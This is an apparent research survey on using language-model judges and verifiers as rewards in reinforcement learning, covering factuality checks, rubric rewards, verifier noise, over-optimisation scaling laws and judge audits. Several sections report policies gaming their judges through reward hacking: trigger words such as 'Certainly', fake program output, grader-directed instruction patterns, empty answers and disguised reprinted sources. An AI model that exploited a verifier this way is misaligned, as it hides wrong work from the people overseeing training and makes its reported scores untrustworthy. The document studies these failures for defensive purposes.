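All web searching happens before training. The prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models, and GPT-4.1 selected those whose recorded replies contain checkable facts. The researchers used each recorded reply as a Google query, stored up to ten of the resulting pages, and discarded prompts with fewer than three pages. The stored pages therefore match the OpenAI model's reply and may not cover other aspects of the subject that the policy writes about.

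During training, the policy writes eight answers to each prompt. For each answer, BM25, a word-matching formula, retrieves the eight 512-token chunks of the stored pages that best match the prompt and answer. Qwen3-32B then reads the chunks, the prompt and the whole answer in one pass. The reward is 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. This is two to four times as fast as rewarding with VeriScore. A typical run of 2,000 steps, with 16 prompts per step, requires about 256,000 verdicts.

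The Washington team compared this reward with others on Qwen3-8B, which also answered from memory:

| Training | Long-form errors | Short-form errors | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Qwen3-8B) | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 |
| DPO on pairs labelled by VeriScore | 53.4 | 57.2 | 53.0 |
| Judge of overall quality | 65.4 | 58.4 | 55.0 |
| VeriScore reward | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 |
| Binary reward | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 |

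Long-form errors are the percentage of claims in an answer that retrieved passages don't support. Short-form errors are the percentage of questions answered wrongly when the model is allowed to say "I don't know". AlpacaEval measures how often GPT-4.1 prefers a model's answers to reference answers, adjusted for length.

Training against a judge of overall quality, which had no evidence to consult, made long answers less accurate. In the team's example, this judge raised its score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale after someone corrected the answer's factual error. The binary reward cut errors the most and lowered the AlpacaEval score by less than one point, while the VeriScore reward lowered it by 12.5. The AlpacaEval comparison may be unfair to VeriScore, because the description of this baseline mentions no preference term, and in Meta's experiments adding one raised the win rate from 43.5%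 to 54.4%.

The binary reward worked mainly by making the policy make fewer claims. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct ones barely moved, from 8.8 to 8.6. Short answers changed in a similar way. On PopQA, a set of questions about more and less famous subjects, the reported rates imply that the original model got about 204 of every 1,000 questions right and 712 wrong. The trained policy got about 180 right and 268 wrong, and abstained on the other 552. When the prompt required an answer, its accuracy was 20.6%, against 20.2% before training, so the training had not erased its knowledge.

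### Why the policy kept answering

A policy that replied "I don't know" to everything would get a perfect score under this reward, but training did not produce one.

Part of the explanation lies in the exact solution to the training objective, in which the best policy multiplies each of the starting model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$. With a reward of 0 or 1 and $\beta = 0.001$, an accepted answer gains a factor of $e^{1000}$ over a rejected one. Rejected answers practically disappear, but all accepted answers gain the same factor, so their probabilities relative to one another stay as they were:

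$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \approx \begin{cases} \dfrac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{accepted} \mid x)} & \text{if the judge accepts } y, \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the starting model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, answers wrongly 78%, and abstains 2%. If the judge makes no mistakes, the best policy answers correctly 91% of the time and abstains 9%. On a question that the starting model never gets right, the best policy always abstains. If the judge instead rated answers from 0 to 10, with the same $\beta$, a difference of a tenth of a point between two true answers would multiply their relative probability by $e^{100}$, and the judge's stylistic preferences would determine which answer the policy gives.

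The solution also shows why the KL penalty matters. Every policy that writes only acceptable answers earns the same reward, so only the penalty distinguishes the useful ones from the rest. If it is too weak, training can drift towards the acceptable answers that are easiest to find, such as short ones. If each claim has a 5% chance of being contradicted, an answer with ten claims passes 60% of the time and one with 30 claims passes 21%.

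The Washington team saw this happen with $\beta$ at 0.001, when the policy wrote brief, uninformative answers and its AlpacaEval score fell. At 0.003, its answers stayed detailed. But the team also gives 0.001 as the setting for its main run on the 8-billion-parameter model, so perhaps the failure occurred in the 4-billion-parameter one. As a further safeguard, the team stopped a run once a saved version of the policy lost more than 10% on any of ten general benchmarks. AlpacaEval is one of the ten, so the small loss reported on it is partly a result of this stopping rule.

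Other versions of the reward also failed. When the reward was the share of claims without a contradiction, the policy wrote true statements that were less relevant to the question. With a factuality rating from 0 to 10, it learned the style that the verifier scored highly. A pass-or-fail reward, with a VeriScore threshold of 0.5, was also sensitive to style. With the ordinary VeriScore reward, the policy shifted to broad statements that are trivially true.

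### What the verdict lets through

The instructions to Qwen3-32B explicitly allow information that the documents neither contain nor contradict, so the invented café would pass. This makes the reward's standard weaker than the team's stated aim, which defines a correct answer as one that the evidence fully supports.

The human labels from the VeriScore study give an idea of how much weaker a check for contradictions is than a check for support. Of the 144 claims that the search results did not support, a check for contradictions would have rejected nine. The binary reward probably catches a larger share of false claims, because whole web pages contain more than the extracts those annotators saw and because some unsupported claims may be true. Even so, it must leave many invented claims unpenalized.

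Yet the trained policy made far fewer unsupported claims in the long-form evaluation. One likely reason is that the policy cannot see the stored pages. To exploit the gap, it would have to predict which false claims the pages don't mention. It may be better at estimating its own uncertainty about a claim, and if it drops the uncertain claims, it also drops many that the judge would have let through. If so, the reward should work worst on subjects that few web pages cover, because invented claims about them are rarely contradicted. The team's data doesn't settle this, since the team removed prompts with fewer than three stored pages from training. Comparing errors on well-documented and poorly documented subjects would test it directly.

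Learned judges also measured most of the reported improvements, and none of the error rates come from human raters. GPT-4.1 extracted the claims from long answers, and GPT-4.1-mini compared them with ten retrieved passages of 100 words each. GPT-4.1 also graded the PopQA answers and chose the winners on AlpacaEval.

There are two reasons to believe the improvement anyway. First, GPQA, the other source of short questions, is a multiple-choice science test that a program marks by matching the chosen option. Wrong answers there fell from 50.0% to 28.3%, mostly because the policy abstained more. Second, the long-form evaluation used the same instructions for extracting and verifying claims as the VeriScore reward. This would, if anything, have helped the rival policy trained on that reward, which still made slightly more errors.

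### How much a search adds

Both rewards rest on the idea that a judge with evidence is better than one without. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025), from Apple and the University of Cambridge, tests this directly. Its judge compares two answers. A language model decides whether fact-checking, running code or checking arithmetic would help, the system runs the tools the model selects, and the model gives a verdict after seeing the results. If no tool seems useful, the system uses an ordinary judge. The fact-checker is a version of SAFE without the relevance check.

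For long factual answers, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini answer 100 prompts twice. They inserted one to three errors by hand into one answer of each pair and corrected any obvious errors in the other. The gold label is the answer without the inserted errors. In one pair, one answer gives the Leaning Tower of Pisa eight storeys and the other gives it nine.

With a simple prompt asking for the better answer, GPT-4o chose correctly 63% of the time, and the tools raised this to 81%. With a more careful prompt, which among other things told the model to write its own answer before judging, GPT-4o reached 78% by itself and 80% with the tools, a difference of only two pairs out of 100. Better instructions therefore gave the simple judge most of the improvement that searching did, at much lower cost. However, GPT-4o's training covered the Leaning Tower, and what a judge learned in training would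 help less with obscure or recent facts.

When human annotators chose a winner, they agreed with the gold labels about 77% of the time. They declared a tie in 18% of cases, and if each tie counts as half right, their agreement drops to about 72%. The annotators had no special expertise, so the result doesn't show that the judge would beat a fact-checker with time to work. Still, the result makes ordinary human labels a doubtful standard for long factual answers.

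In other areas, the tools helped on some tasks and hurt on others. On difficult programming problems, judges without tools preferred GPT-4's incorrect code over correct code, and the careful-prompt judge was right only 38% of the time. Running the code raised this to 72%. On simpler programming tasks, where the judges were already nearly perfect, the tools lowered agreement by up to nine points. On one set of hard arithmetic problems, the careful prompt without tools did better than every version with them, but on another set of mathematics problems the tools raised its score from 88% to 93%.

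Findeis and colleagues examined 30 of the system's errors on general chat and safety questions and found that it had picked an unsuitable tool in nine of them. Faced with a dangerous request, for example, it fact-checked both replies and preferred the more accurate one to the refusal. Giving GPT-4o a search tool and a code interpreter without the system's fixed sequence of steps brought no notable gain. The system has no separate check on its sources, so a false page can lead to a wrong judgment unless the language model detects the error.

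### Criteria written from search results

A long research report can omit the most important study even if all its statements are true, and neither claim-checking nor a single verdict addresses this problem. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used search to work out what a good answer should contain. Its 8-billion-parameter policy also searches the web and the scientific literature, and writes reports with citations. The judge scores each report against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for that question.

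GPT-4.1 writes the first criteria before training, from documents that a web search has returned for the question. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, then decides how well each report $y$ meets each criterion $r_k$, with a verdict $J$ of 0, 0.5 or 1. The reward is

$$S(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, J(r_k, y)}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}.$$

A rubric for the museum might assign a weight of 3 to giving the current Saturday hours, 1 to mentioning that they changed recently, and −1 to copying a page word for word. An answer that meets the first criterion, half meets the second, and copies a page scores (3 + 0.5 − 1)/4, or 0.625.

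The negative criteria are meant to stop exploitation. At each training step, GPT-4.1 reads the policy's latest reports and the pages they drew on, then writes new criteria for the strengths and faults it finds. If the policy has started copying its sources to make its citations look accurate, a new criterion can penalise that. The system then keeps the added criteria on which the reports' scores vary most. It drops any added criterion that gives every report the same score, because GRPO can't learn from it. This means it drops an added criterion about an error if every report contains that error, but it keeps the criteria written before training.

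Qwen3-8B first learned to imitate research sessions by GPT-5. Reinforcement learning then raised its average score on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, slightly above OpenAI's Deep Research at 64.9. People had written or checked the benchmarks' criteria, so the improvement isn't limited to criteria that GPT-4.1 generated. But training and the benchmarks both used rubrics, so a false statement that no criterion covers can go unpenalized in both. A separate reward for citations partly addresses this problem. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also prepares its evidence in advance, as a checklist of facts for each question, and adds a general preference model and a length penalty.

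### When several sources are one source

None of these judges checks whether its sources are independent. If a news agency gives the wrong date and five newspapers reprint the story, a search returns five pages with the same wrong date. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) examined 256 answers by Tencent's search assistant, all of which had already passed an automatic check for correctness. They found that 33.2% cited several pages that traced back to a single origin.

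Their learned judge receives the question, the retrieved pages and the answer, and applies a fixed series of checks. It first checks whether the main claim has a citation, whether more than one source supports it, and whether those sources have separate origins. It then checks whether the answer identifies any disagreement among the pages, reports it properly, and weighs the sources by authority and date. The answer's label is the number of the first check it fails, from 1 to 6, or 7 if it passes them all. These checks cover some of the conflicts between documents that misled the RAGferee judges.

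Zhao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter judge for these checks and used it to reward a Qwen3-8B policy. They held the retrieved pages fixed, so the policy could only change how it used them. On 512 questions, the average label assigned by Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had no part in the reward, rose from 2.83 to 4.19. The reward did not test whether answers were true, so these figures measure how well the policy used evidence, not whether its answers became more accurate.

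A policy rewarded for independent sources might learn to present reprints as independent. The researchers included a test for this in their evaluation. If all the support in a set of pages comes from one origin, no honest answer can pass the third check, however well written. A label above 3 on such a question means either that the judge has misread the origins or that the policy has learned to pass off copies as corroboration.

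## What a policy does with a judge's errors

Suppose a policy answers 1,000 difficult questions and gets 100 right. A verifier accepts 95% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones, which is 95 right answers and 45 wrong ones. The verifier judges 95% of all the answers correctly, but 32% of the answers it accepts are wrong because the policy produced many more wrong answers than right ones. If the policy had got only 10 questions right, 84% of the accepted answers would be wrong.

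How much harm the 45 mistakes do depends on what they have in common. If they are random, the verifier would accept a different 45 wrong answers on a second reading. Any wrong answer then has a 5% chance of a reward however the policy words it, so the policy does best by getting answers right. But all 45 may open with the same confident phrase, which the verifier always accepts. The false-positive rate is still 5%, but the policy can now earn a reward every time by using the phrase, slightly more often than it would with a right answer.

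*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls a verifier's error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it also depends on the question or on features of the answer. In the exact solution to the training objective, with a reward of 0 or 1 and a very small KL penalty, the policy is almost always right if the verifier makes fresh mistakes each time it reads an answer. If the verifier's verdict on each answer is fixed, the best policy keeps all the accepted answers in their original proportions, and 32% of its answers are wrong.

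### Errors that slow training

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random errors do under GRPO, which compares each answer's reward with the average of its group. Let $J$ be the share of right answers that the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and let $q$ be the share of all answers that it accepts. The average advantage of a right answer over a wrong one is then

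$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{right}] - \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{wrong}] = \frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}.$$

In the example $J$ is 0.90 and $q$ is 0.14, so the gap is about 2.6, compared with 3.3 for a perfect verifier. The push towards right answers therefore keeps 78% of its strength, even though a third of the rewards go to wrong answers. At $J = 0$ the push disappears, and below zero it reverses. On this theory, random error changes how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up, as long as $J$ is positive. When Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs and added random errors to the rewards, its accuracy did switch from rising to falling as $J$ fell below zero.

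Real training runs stop after a fixed number of steps, so slower learning can still produce a worse model. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and found that the harm varied widely. In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with rewards flipped on 40% of the questions scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed with 30% flipped. In Rad and colleagues' experiments, false acceptances did more harm than false rejections at the same $J$.

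The effect of errors also depends on whether they fall on whole groups or single answers. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) found that reversing every reward in up to 15% of groups lowered performance by less than two points, while reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered it by three to nearly five. It acknowledges that a language-model verifier's errors are neither uniform nor independent.

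A developer who knows a verifier's error rates can correct for them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats the verifier as a noisy channel with one rate for false acceptances and another for false rejections, and adjusts training accordingly. Egashira and colleagues point out that this correction amounts to a change in the learning rate. The correction is useful when errors only slow training, but no single false-acceptance rate describes a verifier that rejects most wrong answers and always accepts one particular kind.

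*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives a case between the two. Its reference answers included wrong answers that the model itself had produced. According to Gupta and Joshi, these lowered the score on a mathematics benchmark by nine points when every reference was wrong. Such mistakes can do damage even if they are rare in general, as long as the policy already tends to make them. This is a reason for concern when the policy and its judge come from similar models.

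### Errors the policy can learn

Egashira and colleagues introduced systematic errors into an otherwise exact verifier. They trained policies with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters to add and subtract strings of decimals. A program can check such sums perfectly, so they could track true accuracy alongside the reward.

When the verifier rejected right answers in a certain format, training only slowed down, because the policy learned to use another format. False acceptances had worse effects. One version of the verifier accepted any number close enough to the right one, and within about 50 training steps it was accepting almost every wrong answer. Because nearly every answer then earned the same reward, GRPO-style training had few differences in reward to learn from, and accuracy stopped improving at a mediocre level.

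Two other versions accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy put it at the start of its answers and still did mostly correct arithmetic, and its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When the word was "python", the policy wrote something that looked like a program and then made up the output, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%. Clean training reached 85.6%. The initial rate of false acceptances did not predict these results, and even a word that the policy rarely used could lead to collapse. The outcome depended on what other behaviour came with the word.

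Another comparison, without trigger words, supports the same point. A verifier that accepted near misses on both sides of the right number led only to a plateau, while one that accepted them on just one side led to collapse, even though it made strictly fewer errors. A plausible reason is that the right number remains the safest target when errors fall on both sides, whereas errors on one side reward the policy for aiming away from it.

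Policies also find errors that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of the policy's outputs became the same short opening phrase with no reasoning after it, because the judge accepted it. Five of ten runs against another judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Some systematic errors do much less harm. Weak tests for computer programs raised one policy's training reward by more than eight points but barely changed its accuracy on new problems. The policies that padded their answers with true but irrelevant facts to raise a factuality reward are an intermediate case, since they became more precise but less useful.

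### Over-optimisation and its curves

A preference model's score has no fixed upper limit, so a policy can keep raising it long after its answers have stopped improving. To see when that happens, researchers need to know the true quality of many answers, and paying people to judge them all is too expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a second preference model in place of people. This "gold" judge was the 6-billion-parameter preference model from InstructGPT, and they defined its scores as the true quality. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller preference models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a GPT-3 policy against each smaller model and used the gold judge's scores to measure whether the policy's answers were improving.

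The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller judge's score kept climbing. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. Two curves fit the gold scores well, one for best-of-n selection and one for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. $\alpha$ describes how quickly quality rises at first, and $\beta$ describes how quickly the judge's errors offset that rise. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.2 for best-of-n, quality would peak at $d = 2.5$, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers, and the gain would fall to zero at $d = 5$. The best-of-n formula came from experiments with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

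Larger judges had a smaller $\beta$. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was nearly the same for all of them, so a larger judge barely changes the early gains but lets the policy train longer before quality declines. The second curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With $\alpha$ at 1, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 2.7 to 4.5 and raises the best gold score from 1.36 to 1.79. More training data also helped, although below about 2,000 comparisons the judges barely did better than guessing. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but it peaked at almost the same distance. This surprised Gao and colleagues, who had expected a larger policy to exploit the judge sooner.

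One possible explanation separates the effects of noise from those of unfamiliar text. Suppose the judge's score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. Selecting high-scoring answers then selects partly for quality and partly for luck. If quality and noise have equal variance, each extra point of score brings half a point of quality on average, so quality rises more slowly than the score but does not fall. Quality falls only if the judge errs in a particular direction on answers unlike those it learned from. For instance, longer answers may always have been better in its training data, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers well past the point where this holds.

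The gold judge, the main idea of the design, is also a weak point. Any errors this 6-billion-parameter model made about human preferences were treated as true, so the curves leave out the gap between its labels and what people actually want. The smaller judges also shared its GPT-3 architecture, so they may make some of the same errors.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with newer models, using a 70-billion-parameter gold judge and learned judges of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They found that the best achievable quality grows roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the judge. This growth is very slow, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ only from 2.5 to 3.6. Their theory also implies that the KL divergence a developer can safely allow grows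 with $\log M$. The pattern held when random noise reversed a third of the labels, but they tested only best-of-n selection and a reweighting of sampled answers, and did not train a policy.

### When the KL penalty fails

The KL penalty is meant to stop the policy near the peak. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it worked about as well as ending the run early. For a given divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked the more basic question of whether a small divergence guarantees that a high score reflects real quality. Their title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

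They write the judge's score as true quality plus an error, and the answer turns on how common very large errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Suppose that scores average zero, and that under the starting model an answer scores above $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$ for large $t$. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a billion answers. A policy that produces such answers once in a thousand, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by at least 1. The KL divergence is about

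$$0.001 \times \log\frac{10^{-3}}{10^{-9}} - 0.001 \approx 0.013.$$

If the scores had followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.013 could have raised the average score by at most 0.16. Raising $t$ can make the gain arbitrarily large and the divergence arbitrarily small. This policy answers as before in 999 cases out of 1,000, so if the extreme scores come from errors, its true quality has hardly changed.

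This shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find one. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a penalty would more likely produce a different policy. They also prove a more hopeful result. If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty raises true quality without bound. They admit that the independence assumption is doubtful.

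To see which case applies in practice, the paper examined two openly available preference models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, though one test was ambiguous. The paper also reports a search for token sequences that the larger model would overrate. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have required a divergence of over 13 for a gain of only about 0.02 points. The search could cover only a tiny part of the possible sequences, so worse ones may exist.

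These findings don't explain why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, since errors that are light-tailed and independent of quality shouldn't allow that. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors do depend on quality, because the features that earn undeserved points also make an answer worse. A reward that is always 0 or 1 avoids heavy tails, but a wrong answer that looks acceptable can still earn a 1.

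### Which flaw a policy finds first

A developer who audits a verifier may turn up a dozen kinds of bad answer that it accepts. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, set out to predict which of them a policy will exploit. Their idea is that a flaw matters only if the policy produces the bad answer and the verifier then rewards it. They call the product of the two rates, scaled to one training step, the exposure:

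$$\text{exposure} = N \times \text{propensity} \times \text{false-positive rate}.$$

With $N = 256$ answers per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of answers and is accepted by the verifier 61% of the time receives about three rewards per step. A pattern that the verifier always accepts, but that the policy writes only once in 10,000 answers, receives about one reward every 40 steps.

The policy was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model working on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Seven language models served as judges, comparing the policy's answer with a reference. Lyu and colleagues studied 14 patterns that earlier work had found to fool such judges. None contains an attempt at the problem. Some are stray symbols or random characters, some are bare claims to be correct, and others are phrased as instructions to the grader.

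The policy almost never wrote the patterns on its own, producing them in only 19 of 174,760 answers. The researchers therefore planted them by fine-tuning the policy on its own correct answers, with some replaced by the patterns. They made three versions of the policy and rotated the amounts, so that each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples in one version, 1.2% in another and 4.0% in the third. Before training, they sampled each version 4,000 times on each set of problems, tested the judges on 471 problems, and recorded the exposures. The 36 main runs lasted 300 steps each and included three with nothing planted. The judge's verdict was the only reward, and there was no KL penalty.

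The policy exploited its judge in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the pattern that took hold first was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest false-positive rate in six of these runs, and it was the one the policy wrote most often in two. In five runs, neither was true.

Exposure also predicted when exploitation would begin. It began after the pattern had been rewarded a few hundred times, so doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of steps before it began. For an exposure of 3.1, the fitted formula gives a start at about step 87. In a later run with an exposure of 3.3, the policy began exploiting the judge at step 60, which was earlier than the best estimate of 82 but within the predicted range.

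The planted patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs, so the researchers also tested a smaller share. In six more runs, they planted only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose the patterns so that exposure predicted one would take hold first and a single factor predicted the other. Exposure was right in all six runs, but it did not predict what happened afterwards. In three of the runs, a second pattern, which the judge accepted more often, later displaced the first.

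They also tried patching a flaw in four runs by adding a simple rule that rejected one of the patterns. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit next in three of these runs. In the runs where the rule blocked the previously exploited pattern, it delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps, and the policy switched to another pattern.

### Why hard prompts matter

All 12 cases of exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. The policy never exploited a judge on easy problems (those solved five to seven times in eight), even when a pattern's exposure was as high as 9.4.

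The reason lies in how GRPO scales its rewards. In a group of eight, if the judge accepts a share $q$ of the answers, each accepted answer gets an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

A passing answer's advantage is about 2.5 if it is the only one of eight to pass, and about 0.5 if six pass. Early in training, the judges that could be fooled accepted about a fifth of the answers to hard problems and nearly two thirds of those to easy ones, so an accepted exploit's advantage was about 2.6 times as large on the hard problems.

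A second effect reinforces the first. A pattern becomes more common only if the judge accepts it more often than the average answer in its group. A pattern that passes 61% of the time does no better than an ordinary attempt on easy problems, but it passes three times as often as one on hard problems. This is awkward for developers because a policy has the most to learn from hard problems, and a written reference or a person's quick check is least likely to settle whether an answer to them is correct.

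### The more accurate judge

Two of the judges were a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek and the same model fine-tuned as a verifier. On the policy's own answers, half of them right and half wrong, the fine-tuned version was correct 97.9% of the time and the original 93.3%. The policy exploited the fine-tuned version in all three runs on hard problems and the original in only one, although a developer would naturally choose the fine-tuned version for its accuracy. Fine-tuning had made the judge better at ordinary answers but worse at two of the patterns, which it accepted on 63% and 61% of problems, compared with 13% and 37% for the original.

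Static accuracy, which is accuracy measured on a fixed set of answers, could hardly have revealed this. It is an average over the answers in the test, and the patterns made up about 0.01% of what the policy originally wrote, so a judge that accepted every one of them would lose at most 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. Training then changes the mixture of answers, and the policy produces more of those that the average barely counted. Across the main judges and both sets of problems, static accuracy was worse than guessing at predicting which patterns the policy would exploit.

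The judge's ordinary error rate can also change during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that had no reference answers and rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. If a policy's wrong answers become harder to catch in the same way, a test on its early answers will make the judge look much safer than it is. But Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has yet directly measured how fast exploitable errors become more common over a training run.

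### Judges that resisted, and what the patterns leave out

The smallest of the seven judges, a 0.5-billion-parameter verifier called xVerify, accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 0.4% of problems, and the policy did not exploit it in any of its six runs. It writes a one-word verdict without reasoning first, which may help, since Gupta and Joshi also report that verifiers that classify answers directly resist such patterns better than those that write out an argument.

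Larger judges varied in how well they rejected the patterns. Qwen3.6-35B accepted 13 of them on at most 3.2% of problems but the remaining one on 84.7%. When that pattern made up only 0.3% of the fine-tuning examples, the policy failed to exploit it, as predicted from its exposure. Qwen3.8-27B accepted one pattern on 1.5% of problems, another on 0.4%, and the other 12 never. Lyu and colleagues calculated that these rates were too low to exploit and did not train a policy against this judge. So a judge can avoid these particular flaws without being large.

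The experiment covers one small policy, one kind of problem, and judges that could compare each answer with a reference. The 12 exploited runs started from three versions of the policy. No run without planted patterns led to exploitation within 300 steps, so the study provides much less evidence about how often policies find flaws unaided than about which flaw they will find first. A larger policy might also find patterns outside the list of 14.

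For judges that work from documents, the likelier errors are ones the policy makes routinely, without anyone planting them. In Roit and colleagues' summarisation experiment, training doubled the share of supported summaries, but unsupported summaries that the entailment classifier accepted made up at least 37% of the output before training and at least 38% after.

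## How a judge's errors can be found

Roit and colleagues learned how many unsupported summaries their classifier accepted by having people read the summaries of 100 articles. A fault that appears in more than a third of a policy's answers is hard to miss in a sample of that size. Many faults start out far rarer, and the methods developers use most can't detect some of them.

### Tests with known answers

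Researchers usually test a judge on answers whose quality has already been decided. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users. In five domains, the judge scores one right answer and three wrong ones for each prompt, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. The sixth, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". For these questions, a good judge scores every right answer above every wrong one and gives the right ones similar scores.

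| Domain | Prompts | Where the labels come from | Skywork-Reward-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models that agree | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Programs | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 183 | Majority vote, then a check by hand | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o with rubrics, then a check by hand | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | Wrong answers written to an altered prompt | 98.4 |
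| Ties | 102 | The researchers | 81.2 |

The last column gives the scores of an 8-billion-parameter preference model that had the highest average of the models tested, 84.1%. Its lowest score was on precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", where a program can check which answer is right. Claude Opus 4, used as a generative judge, scored 41.9% on these instructions.

For the factuality domain, Malik and colleagues kept an answer only if two language models gave it the same verdict, and they spot-checked the results. This removes doubtful answers, which may be the ones a judge most needs testing on. Any false answer that both models judge to be true also stays in the test with the wrong label. None of the six domains tests agreement with a supplied document, so a developer of a grounded preference model would need other tests too.

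The benchmark predicts how well a judge selects answers better than it predicts how well the judge trains a policy. Malik and colleagues had one 8-billion-parameter policy write 16 answers to each question from seven standard test sets, then used each of 113 preference models to select the best one. The models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they selected. The researchers also trained the policy with PPO against 17 of the judges. The weakest judges produced weaker policies, but judges scoring from 49.8% to 68.5% on the benchmark produced policies of about the same quality. Some of the highest-scoring judges produced clearly worse policies, because they had started from a different model than the policy or had been trained on different prompts.

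In best-of-16 selection, the judge scores much the same kind of answer as in the benchmark, whereas PPO changes the answers. This probably explains part of the difference. The change also limits any fixed test, which can reveal a weakness only on the kinds of answer it includes. For this reason, the policy in Lyu and colleagues' experiments could exploit the more accurate judge more often.

Developers can also tune their judges to a popular test. Leading judges scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. Malik and colleagues also found that scores on the two versions matched less closely for published judges than for judges they had trained themselves, which they take as a possible sign of such tuning.

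### When the label is wrong

A judge that disagrees with a gold label may be right. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) looked for wrong labels in HH-RLHF, a set of conversations published by Anthropic in which people marked the more helpful or less harmful of two replies. Developers use its test set of 8,552 pairs to measure how well preference models match human choices.

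Having a strong model reread every pair would be expensive, so the researchers first looked for labels that conflict with those of similar conversations. For each pair they found the 15 most similar conversations in the dataset. They showed a language model one of these neighbours with its label, then measured how much this changed the probability the model gave to the label under examination:

$$\Delta_{ij} = \log P(\text{label}_i \mid \text{neighbour}_j,\, \text{pair}_i) - \log P(\text{label}_i \mid \text{pair}_i).$$

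A strongly negative value means that the neighbour's label is evidence against the recorded label. The researchers averaged the values over the neighbours and flagged the 450 pairs with the most extreme averages in either direction. High averages are also suspicious, because they tend to occur when the model assigned the recorded label a very low probability before it was given any neighbours.

Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared each flagged pair with the neighbour that contradicted it most, and confirmed 191 wrong labels. When Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 repeated the comparison, at least two of the three models confirmed 118 errors, and all three confirmed only 38. These counts cover only the flagged pairs, so they aren't estimates for the whole test set. In a random sample, Gemini marked 18.4% of labels wrong, which would mean nearly 1,600 wrong labels in the full set. But the three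 models differed mainly in their threshold for marking a label wrong, so the 18.4% depends heavily on Gemini's threshold.

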